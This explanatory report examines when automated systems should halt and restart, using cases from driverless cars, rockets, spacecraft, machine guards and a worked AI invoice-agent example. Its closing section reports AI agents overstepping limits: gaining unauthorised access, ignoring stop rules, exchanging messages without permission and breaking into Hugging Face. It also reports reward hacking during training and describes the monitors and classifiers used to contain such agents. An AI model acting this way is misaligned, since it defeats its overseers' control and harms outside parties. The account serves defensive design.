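A rough calculation, here with invented figures, can help with the choice. Suppose a car stopped in the lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash each minute, and a car on the shoulder has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Moving with the fault still present carries a one-off risk of 0.5%, and a recovery truck is 30 minutes away.

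| Where the car is and what it does | Risk from moving | Risk from waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane, stays | None | 3% | 3% |
| In the lane, limps to the shoulder and waits | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.53% |
| On the shoulder, stays | None | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| On the shoulder, rejoins traffic | 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

The car in the lane should move and the car on the shoulder should stay, even though both have the same fault. In the earlier comparison between *p* × *H* and *W*, the loss from waiting also includes the risk of a crash, and it grows by the minute. If the truck could reach the car in the lane in about five minutes, staying would be no more dangerous than moving.

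Sometimes a car has no acceptable place to stop. The researchers suggest preventing this before the trip by keeping the car off roads where its minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable place. A motorway section without a shoulder might then be off limits, even if the car could drive along it without difficulty.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres before it stopped again.

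The following month, in its recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise attributed the second movement to the collision detection system, which had misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the software normally pulled the car out of traffic, but this collision required the car to stay still. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise's remedy was new software that would keep the car stationary after this kind of collision.

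The first stop worked, but the car then moved again. Under the sorting questions, it would have stayed stopped until a person reviewed the halt, for two reasons. The car could not reliably detect whether a person was underneath, and its software chose the next movement using collision data that turned out to be wrong. If the car had waited, a remote worker might have seen the pedestrian through the cameras or learned about her from a witness.

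Tandon and colleagues write that, in what appears to be the same collision, a sudden stop did more harm because it left the pedestrian pinned under a tyre. In the recall report, however, the car did further harm when it moved off, so the remedy was to make the car stay stopped.

Pulling over is normally a way of reaching the minimal risk condition, so a designer may not think of it as a restart. The EU's rule on traffic accidents, which never applied to this car, has the same weakness. It requires a vehicle to stop and then aim for the minimal risk condition, and it blocks only the return to *normal operation* until someone or something has confirmed that the vehicle is safe. Pulling over right after a collision could therefore count as part of the safety manoeuvre and be allowed before that confirmation.

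After a collision, a restart rule should prevent a driverless vehicle from moving, even to improve safety, until a person has established that nobody is under or against it. An exception may be necessary when staying is clearly more dangerous, for example on a level crossing with a train approaching, but the designers should define it in advance rather than rely on a general instruction to clear the road.

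### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff for a confirmation check before it crosses. The company had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

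The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for checks spiked, and the staff fell behind. Some cars waited at intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's passenger service. The timeline was as follows:

- At about noon, some signals were already dark, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours.
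- At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual number, and replies slowed.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.
- The next day, service resumed, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The filing counts 1,593 *stoppage events*, the commission's term for stops in which a car stands for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) overstates the number of cars when it refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis.

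#### Were the holds unnecessary?

More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which suggests that most of the cars had nothing physically wrong with them. The cause was known, and the cars already had a procedure for it. Cars that could have crossed safely without a reply did not need to wait.

A car that drove on after a reply may have needed it, for example if a police officer was directing traffic at the intersection, so the figure doesn't prove that all of the cars could have driven on without one. Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, and says that only an expert review of each stop could show whether remote help was necessary. To settle the question, one would need to know how often the staff told a car not to cross.

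Where the cars waited was a separate mistake. Even if a confirmation is justified, a car should avoid waiting for it in an intersection. It could send the request while still approaching, or pull over if no reply arrives within a set time. The time limit would change only where the car waits, and the car would still need the confirmation before continuing.

The halts delayed passengers and also took up emergency workers' time. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials said one emergency dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Dispatchers made 31 calls to that line, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars, and that first responders had moved a car by hand in two cases.

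### How many reviewers a fleet needs

The load on remote staff depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes:

people occupied = requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60.

A hypothetical fleet that sends 60 requests an hour, each taking two minutes to handle, keeps two people busy. At 1,200 requests an hour, it would keep forty busy.

A company whose records show an average of 60 requests an hour might employ four people, who can answer 120 an hour, to be safe. This would be reasonable if each request had its own cause, such as a badly parked lorry on one street and faded lane markings on another. The requests would then arrive independently and exceed about 85 in only around one hour in a thousand.

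A power cut affects hundreds of cars at once, so their requests are not independent. Suppose it produces 1,200 requests in one hour of the year, while every other hour has 60. The yearly average rises only from 60 to 60.13 an hour, so the company could hardly tell from the average that it will ever need forty people.

The four workers would answer 120 requests in that hour and leave 1,080 cars waiting. If requests then fell back to 60 an hour, the backlog would shrink by 60 an hour and take 18 hours to clear. A real backlog would not follow this arithmetic exactly, because a waiting car may send no new requests but may also block other cars, which then need help.

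Waymo's daily total can mislead in the same way. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a two-minute check, the checks would have taken about 233 hours. Spread evenly over the 11 hours from noon, they would have occupied 21 people, well below the 70 remote operators that Waymo said at the hearing in March it had for about 3,000 cars nationwide. But if all 829 cars had sent a request at the same moment, 70 people would have needed almost 24 minutes to answer them all, even with no requests from other cities. The two minutes are an assumption, and Waymo has not said that every crossing needed a check.

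The order of the replies matters too. Images from the power cut showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith points out that the company may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system treats each car separately. If ten cars are queuing behind one at an intersection, answering the ten first doesn't let any of them move. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested that a weak system for sorting and assigning requests, which he had seen elsewhere in the industry, could have made the delays keep growing.

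Smith notes that a power cut could also take down wireless communications. The cars would then receive no help, however large the staff. A fleet therefore needs a safe way to wait that does not depend on a reply.

### What changed after the power cut

Waymo's main change was to let one decision cover many cars by marking a whole region as having a blackout. This gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests to remote staff. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a company manager told the hearing that those cars no longer need to contact staff about dark traffic signals.

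During a power outage, a person can confirm the cause once and issue a blackout notice for the affected region, instead of reviewing each stopped car. Cars in that region then treat dark signals as four-way stops and cross without further review. The reviewers' workload no longer grows with the number of dark signals, but a single mistake can affect the whole fleet. If the region includes an intersection where police are directing traffic, a car that relies only on the notice could cross against an officer's signal. Cars should therefore use the notice only as an explanation for the dark lights, and should still stop and request help if they detect anything else unusual. The notice should end when the power returns.

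Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. On 20 December, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after these requests rose sharply. An alert could shorten that delay and keep more cars from driving into the affected area. It acts as a retry limit for the fleet, because hundreds of requests with the same cause require a person to look at the whole system, even if a single request may be routine.

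At the hearing, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added. The city's emergency and fire departments wanted Waymo to connect its software to their notices about areas to avoid, but the representative did not commit to doing so.

#### The critics' case

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car followed a cautious restart rule that was reasonable by itself, but the rule caused trouble when applied to hundreds of cars that shared a limited staff. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem.

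Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Koopman also called for mock disaster drills with city officials. In a story carried by LexisNexis, he said that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now require some proof that the companies could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, damage roads and cut communications all at once, so the blackout notice would solve only part of the problem.

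Smith similarly wants developers, regulators and local officials to plan together for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and cars that block the road. He also thinks Waymo should explain such incidents in more detail and state what it does not yet know.

#### The official response

The state commission asked Waymo how many stops occurred, how long they lasted, what caused them and how they affected emergency services. At a conference in January 2026, the company's representative conceded that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its filing later that month, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in that proceeding. The figures in the filing come from Waymo, not from an independent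 investigation.

City officials disagreed about how serious the problem was. At the March hearing, they presented evidence about the burden on emergency services, which a count of stopped cars does not measure. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that the city and Waymo did agree that they had relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

From 1 July 2026, AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, requires operators of driverless vehicles to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. This addresses the 53-minute wait on the hotline, but not the cars' own requests for confirmation. If a company meets the limit by moving staff from those requests to the phones, the cars may wait longer.

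The blackout notice also covers only one shared cause. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos became stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had championed the city as the birthplace of driverless cars, has since written that California also has to ask whether they can perform reliably under extraordinary conditions.

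## Stopping by default when something unexpected happens

Waymo had foreseen dark traffic signals and given its cars a procedure for them. Designers cannot foresee every condition, so they also need a rule for the ones they did not foresee. The usual choice is a *fail-safe default*, under which the system enters its safe state in any condition that the designers have not expressly cleared for continued operation.

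### The argument for stopping

Engineers cannot list every fault in advance. NASA's *HR-37*, a requirement for spacecraft that carry people, covers catastrophic faults identified during development and those identified only during a mission, so NASA evidently expects engineers to miss some during development.

An owner can use a machine's log to estimate the chance that the next halt will have a cause the log doesn't contain. Suppose the machine has halted 400 times, and eight of the causes in the log occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides eight by 400 to give a 2% chance. This assumes that the machine keeps doing the same work in the same surroundings. If the owner moves it to a hotter building or feeds it a heavier product, the chance may be much higher.

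Nobody has estimated *p* for an unlisted fault, so *p* × *H* cannot be compared with *W*. Nobody has tested a check for whether the fault has gone, either. A machine that restarts anyway relies on checks its designers wrote for other faults.

Stopping also usually keeps more options open. If a bakery oven shuts off its gas because of an odd reading, the baker may lose a batch of bread but can inspect the oven and relight it. If the oven stays on and the reading came from a gas leak, the gas could explode, and nobody can undo that. The argument is weaker where waiting also removes options. A ship that stops its engine near rocks may drift onto them before anyone finds the fault.

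A system can detect many faults that its designers did not anticipate, though not identify them, by comparing its readings with a description of normal operation. For example, NASA's Juno spacecraft, which orbits Jupiter, enters a protective mode if its computer finds that conditions "are not as expected", according to *Juno Spacecraft in Safe Mode for Latest Jupiter Flyby*, a status report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the mission. This method misses any fault that produces normal-looking readings, such as a level sensor stuck at a plausible depth.

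### Permission and prohibition

Computer security has a similar rule, called "fail-safe defaults", under which a computer refuses access to a file unless somebody has expressly permitted it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it in the mid-1970s as one of eight design principles, which Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* reviews.

The two rules differ most when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose an administrator sets the access rights for 1,000 files and overlooks 20. If access requires permission, nobody can open those 20 files, and the first person who needs one will complain. If access is allowed unless prohibited, anyone can open them, and this could go on for years because it doesn't interrupt anybody's work.

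Designers of restart rules can likewise list the faults that may clear themselves and latch everything else, or list the faults that must latch and let everything else clear itself. If the designer forgets five of a controller's 200 fault codes, the first kind of list may cause unnecessary holds, which operators will notice. With the second, the machine restarts after all five faults, and the mistake may stay hidden until a restart injures somebody. The six sorting questions follow the first approach, since a halt latches if nobody can answer them.

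The analogy holds well for restarting. A machine in a safe state stays there if the controller blocks the restart, just as a file stays unchanged if the computer blocks attempts to open it.

Refusing by default is less reliable as a rule for deciding when to stop, because stopping changes the physical world, and the process under control may continue without its controller. Refusing can do harm in computing too. An intruder who locks out authorised users has breached security even without reading a file, and a system that shuts down at anything unusual makes it easy to lock them out.

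Cryptosmith illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which never lets outsiders in but lets people inside leave in an emergency. If the door also stayed locked from the inside, it would protect the stock but trap customers in a fire. The safe default therefore depends on who is trying to open the door and why.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, controllers at Kourou in French Guiana halted the countdown for the first Ariane 5 rocket because of poor visibility. The rocket stood safely on its pad until they launched it about an hour later. Some 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, the rocket's two guidance units shut themselves down, and the rocket broke up. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official Inquiry Board's report, explains how this happened.

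The two units, called inertial reference systems, measured the rocket's movement and orientation. They had identical hardware and software. One sent its measurements to the main computer, while the other ran in parallel as a backup.

Both units also ran an alignment program that was useful only before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On the earlier Ariane 4, this had let controllers resume the countdown quickly after a late hold, instead of waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers left the software unchanged because it had worked well.

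The alignment program calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit and the conversion failed.

The engineers knew that conversions could fail in this way. They had identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity, and because they believed, wrongly in the case of the horizontal velocity, that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the values small enough.

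The specification required the unit to respond to any error of this kind by reporting a failure, saving the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The backup did this first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The main computer treated diagnostic data in the active unit's last output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

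#### Why the shutdown did not make the rocket safe

Both units stopped as the specification required, which left the rocket nearly 4 kilometres up with its engines firing and no guidance. The case illustrates Kopetz's distinction between the computer and the thing it controls.

The Board traced the specification to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chip burns out in one unit, it makes sense to shut that unit down and use the other. But a design error is present in both units, and the same flight can trigger it in both. In this case, the specification caused the shutdown of "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

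A self-clearing halt would not have saved the rocket either. According to Lions, restarting a unit in flight is not feasible, because attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

Ending only the alignment program would probably have left the flight data intact, since the failed calculation no longer had any purpose. The Board recommended switching that program off after lift-off and considering ways to confine errors to the task in which they occur. It also recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best effort data".

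A unit should send its best estimate only if it also marks the estimate as doubtful and the main computer has a tested procedure for using such data. On Qantas flight 72, one unit kept sending false angles of attack marked as valid, which was worse than sending nothing.

The Board still wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. Ariane 4's record could not show that the software was correct for Ariane 5, because the new rocket flew a different trajectory and nobody had tested the units with that trajectory. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem.

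### Safe mode in spacecraft

Spacecraft designers have a stopped state that usually works, called *safe mode*. NASA (1999) explained that all its robotic planetary spacecraft carry software that stops non-critical activity after an unexpected event and maintains the radio link with Earth. When Cassini's software detected a problem on the way to Saturn, the spacecraft reset its estimate of its orientation, turned so that it would not overheat or freeze, and waited for commands.

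Safe mode is a latched halt because the spacecraft resumes normal work only when controllers tell it to. JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* states that Cassini entered safe mode whenever it detected a condition that required action from the ground. Cassini then stopped sending scientific data and sent only data about its own state.

Such a long wait is acceptable because a coasting spacecraft has little to do. It keeps moving along its path and can wait for days if its antenna and power supply work. In the case JPL describes, engineers doubted that Cassini would be fully operational before its next flyby of Saturn's moon Titan, but it had 53 more planned.

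Controllers can also restore functions in stages. After an earlier halt, they had to correct Cassini's course before its recovery was complete. The Planetary Society's *Update on Cassini's safing situation* describes how they sent the engine burn commands directly instead of relying on the usual background program. Safe mode had switched off the reaction wheels, which normally helped turn the spacecraft, so Cassini turned with its thrusters alone. The recovery continued after the 83.4-second burn.

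#### When waiting would lose the mission

Cassini could not wait when it reached Saturn. It had to slow down by about 1,400 miles per hour to enter orbit, according to Spaceflight Now. Harwood (2004) reported in *Cassini 'go' for Saturn orbit insertion burn* that the spacecraft would do this with a 96-minute engine burn, following stored instructions.

A radio signal takes more than an hour to travel between Saturn and Earth. If Cassini had stopped its engine and signalled for help, the answer would have arrived more than two hours later, after the burn should have ended. Without enough braking, the spacecraft would have flown past Saturn. *Challenge*, a University of Washington lecture slide on the manoeuvre, notes that the engines would have been idle for several years. This made the risk of a fault higher than usual.

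*Fault Protection* (1995), a JPL design practice that lists Cassini among the missions that used it, says the main purpose of automatic fault protection is to put the spacecraft in a safe state in which it can receive commands, "except during critical event periods". *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* defines critical events as sequences that must succeed for the mission to reach its goals. They include orbit insertion and the final stages of a landing, when stopping work would not keep the lander from hitting the ground.

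This does not mean that engineers turned off every protective response for the burn. Before Cassini arrived, Spaceflight Now reported on a mission briefing that included a plan to watch the spacecraft's radio signal for signs of "safing events", so controllers still considered one possible. Some faults also make it useless or harmful to continue. For example, if the spacecraft were pointing the wrong way, its engine could push it further off course.

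During a critical event, fault protection should therefore try to complete the task, for example by switching to backup equipment, and enter safe mode afterwards. The designers should define this exception to stopping by default in advance and keep it as short as possible. They should also make it end automatically, because otherwise a spacecraft could stay unprotected for months after a one-hour manoeuvre.

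### Stops that lead people to disable safeguards

Critics of stopping by default object that frequent halts give workers a reason to disable safeguards, for instance by fixing a spare magnet to a gate switch so that the gate always appears closed. A strict stopping rule could then leave a machine less safe than a lenient rule would.

German accident insurers have twice surveyed the bypassing of protective devices on machines. No reliable estimates existed before the first survey, according to Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, report 940 replies to a questionnaire given to safety experts at the insurers' training centres. On average, the experts estimated that workers in metalworking companies had permanently disabled 14% of protective devices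 and temporarily disabled another 23%, or 37% in total. Inspectors also documented 202 individual cases and asked the machine operators for their views.

The second survey ran from 2020 to 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that 839 people took part, most of them safety professionals. The researchers recruited them through trade fairs, seminars, trade journals and social media advertisements. On average, respondents estimated that workers had permanently disabled safeguards on 10% of machines and temporarily disabled them on another 17.2%.

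These figures are estimates by people who attended a course or answered an invitation, not the results of inspecting a random sample of machines. The drop from 37% to 27.2% doesn't show an improvement, because the first figure is a share of protective devices in metalworking and the second is a share of machines in many industries. In woodworking and metalworking alone, the second survey's figure was 39.6% of machines.

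The size of the resulting harm is even less certain. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports about 10,000 injuries a year from disabled safeguards. In its questionnaire, DGUV asked only whether an accident or near accident had ever occurred, so that figure could not have come from the answers alone. About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident.

DGUV's survey shows that people disable safeguards that get in their way, but it supports the objection only indirectly because DGUV did not ask how often the machines stopped. About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently disabled movable guards, which have to be opened and closed by hand. Only 15% said this of devices such as light curtains, which DGUV says people generally find less of a hindrance. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63%) as the occasion for disabling safeguards, ahead of setting up and repairing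 machines.

#### Removing the motive

These findings also suggest that manufacturers could reduce tampering by providing safe ways to set up and troubleshoot machines. A mechanic looking for the cause of a jam often has to watch the machine move. If it cannot move while the guard is open, and the manufacturer has provided no other safe way to observe it, the mechanic has to disable the guard to do the job. Lüken and colleagues found machines with some operating modes that were unusable without tampering. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise attributes tampering to a lack of safe solutions for setup and troubleshooting, and describes reducing the incentive to tamper as the key to the problem.

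A manufacturer could add a mode in which the machine moves slowly, and only while the mechanic holds down a switch. Better diagnosis also helps. Suppose a labelling machine halts 30 times a shift, and the operator spends four minutes each time looking for the blocked sensor behind the main guard, or two hours in total. If the display identified the sensor and a small hatch gave safe access to it, each halt might take one minute, or half an hour per shift. The machine would stop just as often, but the operator would have much less reason to disable the guard.

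When DGUV asked in the second survey what helps to prevent tampering, 72% of respondents chose this kind of approach, which it called "intelligent safeguards". Examples include cameras that distinguish people from machinery and controls that detect a disabled safeguard. These are opinions, and DGUV did not compare machines before and after such changes.

Better equipment will not remove every motive for disabling safeguards, because some workers do it to save time and some managers let them. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the tampering. An estimated 33% of machines were affected where managers tolerated tampering, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may cause tampering, or managers may tolerate it because their machines are hard to operate otherwise. Owners therefore need to enforce the use of safeguards as well as improve them. The control system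 can help by checking for implausible signals, such as one showing that a gate stayed shut all day when the operator cleared ten jams behind it.

### A default that depends on the phase of operation

The experience with rockets, spacecraft and machine guards supports a more specific rule than "if in doubt, stop":

- When a system detects a condition that its designers have not cleared for continued operation, it goes to a state that they have shown to be safe for the current phase of operation.
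- If an immediate stop would be dangerous, the system first continues in a reduced form until it can reach that state.
- The halt then stays latched until somebody has classified the condition.

The rule could produce these responses:

| System and phase | First response | Where it waits for review |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket on the launch pad | Stop the countdown | On the pad |
| Rocket in flight | End only the failed task and steer with the best data left | Nowhere; engineers review the fault after the flight |
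| Spacecraft coasting | Suspend scientific work | In safe mode |
| Spacecraft entering orbit | Switch to backup equipment and complete the burn | In safe mode, once in orbit |
| Cable car between stations | Travel slowly to the nearest station | At the station, with the doors open |

NASA's HR-37 allows a "degraded-but-stable" state when full recovery is impossible. For driverless vehicles, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) sets out responses ranging from finishing the trip at lower speed to parking and, if necessary, stopping in the lane.

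Reduced operation needs limits, because the system is moving with a fault that nobody understands. The cable car should have a maximum speed and a maximum time to reach the station. Without a time limit, an owner who needs the income may keep it running slowly for weeks. The car should also stop at once if it detects something that makes travelling more dangerous than hanging in the air, such as a rope slipping out of its guide wheels.

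An unexpected fault can also damage the equipment that brings the system to its safe state. Designers can reduce this risk by making the system need as few working parts as possible to reach that state. For example, a brake held open by electric power and closed by springs will still close if the power fails. Designers also have to test the response in each phase in which the system may need it, which nobody did with Ariane 5's guidance units.

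#### Classifying the condition

A reviewer classifies an unexpected condition by working through the sorting questions and recording whether the same halt may clear itself next time. The reviewer does not always need a full explanation of the cause. Juno entered safe mode on 18 October 2016, when a software monitor triggered a reboot of its computer. According to JPL's *NASA's Juno Mission Exits Safe Mode, Performs Trim Maneuver*, controllers commanded it to leave safe mode six days later, while engineers were still investigating the reboot.

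That was a reasonable decision because a repeat was likely to do little harm. If the fault returned, Juno could enter safe mode again and perhaps lose the data from another flyby. By April 2025, it had unexpectedly entered safe mode four times since reaching Jupiter, and JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025) reports that it recovered fully each time. The same reasoning would not justify restarting a metal press after an unexplained stroke, because another stroke could injure someone.

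Stopping by default is more practical when reviewers record which kinds of halt may safely clear themselves, because a person then needs to review each of those kinds only once. If reviewers merely release each halt without recording a decision, the same harmless condition will stop the machine again, and the operators will soon have a reason to disable whatever detects it.

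## Halt rules for AI agents: a worked example

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses a series of steps and carries them out with software tools, such as a database, an email account or a bank's payment service. This section uses an invented agent that reconciles invoices for a mid-sized company. It compares each supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery note, enters the result in the company's ledger and pays matching invoices of up to £5,000 each. It handles about 300 invoices a day and passes the doubtful ones to the accounts staff.

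The language model does not hold the bank password. An ordinary program, the *controller*, receives each action the model proposes, checks it against the company's rules, and either carries it out or refuses it. The controller also imposes and ends the halts.

### How a halted agent differs from a halted machine

When a press stops, the ram stays where it is and a technician can inspect it. But much of the agent's work takes effect in other organisations' systems. If the controller halts the agent just after it has sent a payment, the bank will still process the payment, and the supplier may have the money an hour later. A reviewer therefore has to find out what has already happened in those systems before deciding whether to restart the agent.

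The agent's own account is poor evidence of whether a payment went through. After a lost connection, it may report "payment failed" when it only failed to receive a reply. It may also hold on to a mistaken idea of its situation. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models started with the information that their surroundings were simulated. When they met evidence of a connection to the real internet, they may have interpreted it to fit that belief. This finding is preliminary, but it is a good reason for the controller to check payments with the bank rather than the agent.

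A halted agent may also look for another way to finish its task. Anthropic warns that agents often do this when a task is impossible, which makes them more likely to act outside their limits. A written instruction to stop may not prevent this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, whose author uses coding agents every day, describes one that ignored a rule written in capitals and twice uploaded code to a shared repository. The controller therefore has to block the tools themselves during a halt. The agent also needs a permitted way to give up, such as marking an invoice "unresolved", because some invoices cannot be reconciled.

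### Repeating an action without repeating its effect

An action is *idempotent* if doing it again has no further effect. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, because the status is the same after one attempt or five. Subtracting £480 from a balance is not, because each repeat takes off another £480.

Some payment services let customers make payments idempotent. The controller sends a unique reference, called an *idempotency key*, with each payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the result of the first one instead of paying again.

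Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments in about two months, averaging £480 each. The controller loses the reply to 2% of them, and half of those payments have gone through. If it resends all 200 without keys, it pays 100 suppliers twice, overpaying by £48,000. If it resends none, 100 suppliers wait for their money until somebody notices. With keys, it can resend all 200 and every supplier receives one payment.

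Keys can fail in several ways:

- The controller creates the key but does not save it before the first attempt. If the controller then crashes, the retry goes out with a new key and the bank pays again.
- The key belongs to the attempt and not to the invoice. A language model that starts an invoice afresh may propose the same payment as if it were new. The controller should build the key from the supplier number, the invoice number and the instalment, so that the repeat gets the same key.
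- The bank forgets old keys. If it keeps them for 24 hours and a halt lasts from Friday to Monday, resending the request pays the supplier twice. The controller has to look up the payment instead.

Emails are harder to protect from duplication, because mail systems usually deliver both copies if a message is sent twice. The controller should record each message before sending it. If it cannot tell whether a message went out, it should resend only if a missing message would do more harm than a duplicate. For example, a duplicate payment notice is only a nuisance, but a duplicate order for goods may lead to a second delivery.

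### Checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a saved record of the work from which a system can resume. The invoice controller saves an entry describing each action before taking it, and another entry with the result. If the server crashes at 10:42, the record might show 136 completed payments and one, for invoice 4417, that has a first entry but no result. Only that payment is uncertain, so the controller looks it up at the bank.

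Going back to a checkpoint restores the company's records but does not undo anything outside them. If the controller returned to a checkpoint from 10:00, the records would no longer show the payments made in the 42 minutes after it. The controller has to compare the company's records with the bank's before the agent resumes.

The model's notes are also part of the saved state. Suppose the agent reads a forged email and notes that a supplier has a new bank account. If the checkpoint includes that note, the agent resumes with the same false information. After an integrity fault, the controller should open a fresh session from verified records and leave the notes for the reviewer.

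AI developers also use checkpoints in training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task. The company resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the behaviour. It also changed the training tasks, because the model could have learned it again from the old ones.

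### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to override the system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

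Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Under the article, providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans".

Neither article divides halts into classes or specifies who may release a halt, what that person must check or how often a system may retry. Neither expressly prohibits a system from restarting by itself after somebody has pressed the stop button, though a provider would struggle to call that effective oversight. The Machinery Regulation goes further by making a deliberate start the normal condition for a restart.

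The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk duties from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Paying a company's suppliers is not on the Annex III list, so the invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, but its owner has to write the restart rules either way.

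### How OpenAI and Anthropic ended their 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their work in 2026 after agents acted outside their limits. Their requirements for resuming are useful evidence on release conditions. One of OpenAI's restarts came too early.

In early July, activity by OpenAI's agents brought down a software service that many of its research runs shared. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the security team fixed the faults it knew about and rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed. The leaders of the response did not realise that agents had been using the service to exchange messages without permission, although another team had seen signs of this in late May. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again, and they then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company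 that hosts AI models and data.

#### Releasing the work piece by piece

After discovering the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first restored a restricted way to execute code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. For two weeks, it also paused *reinforcement learning* (training in which a model receives rewards for how well it does on tasks) on its latest models intended for release.

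On 18 August, many workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. The largest planned training run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI also adopted a default of pausing when in doubt. When its monitoring reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. But the activity may continue during those 30 minutes, which is far too long for an agent that can make a payment in a second. The invoice controller should therefore halt before anyone checks whether the alarm is false.

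Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, where models practise tasks. Before resuming its internal evaluations, Anthropic moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It also added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. External evaluations resumed under new practices for the partners who run them. Most of the training resumed after several weeks, but on 31 August some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an updated classifier.

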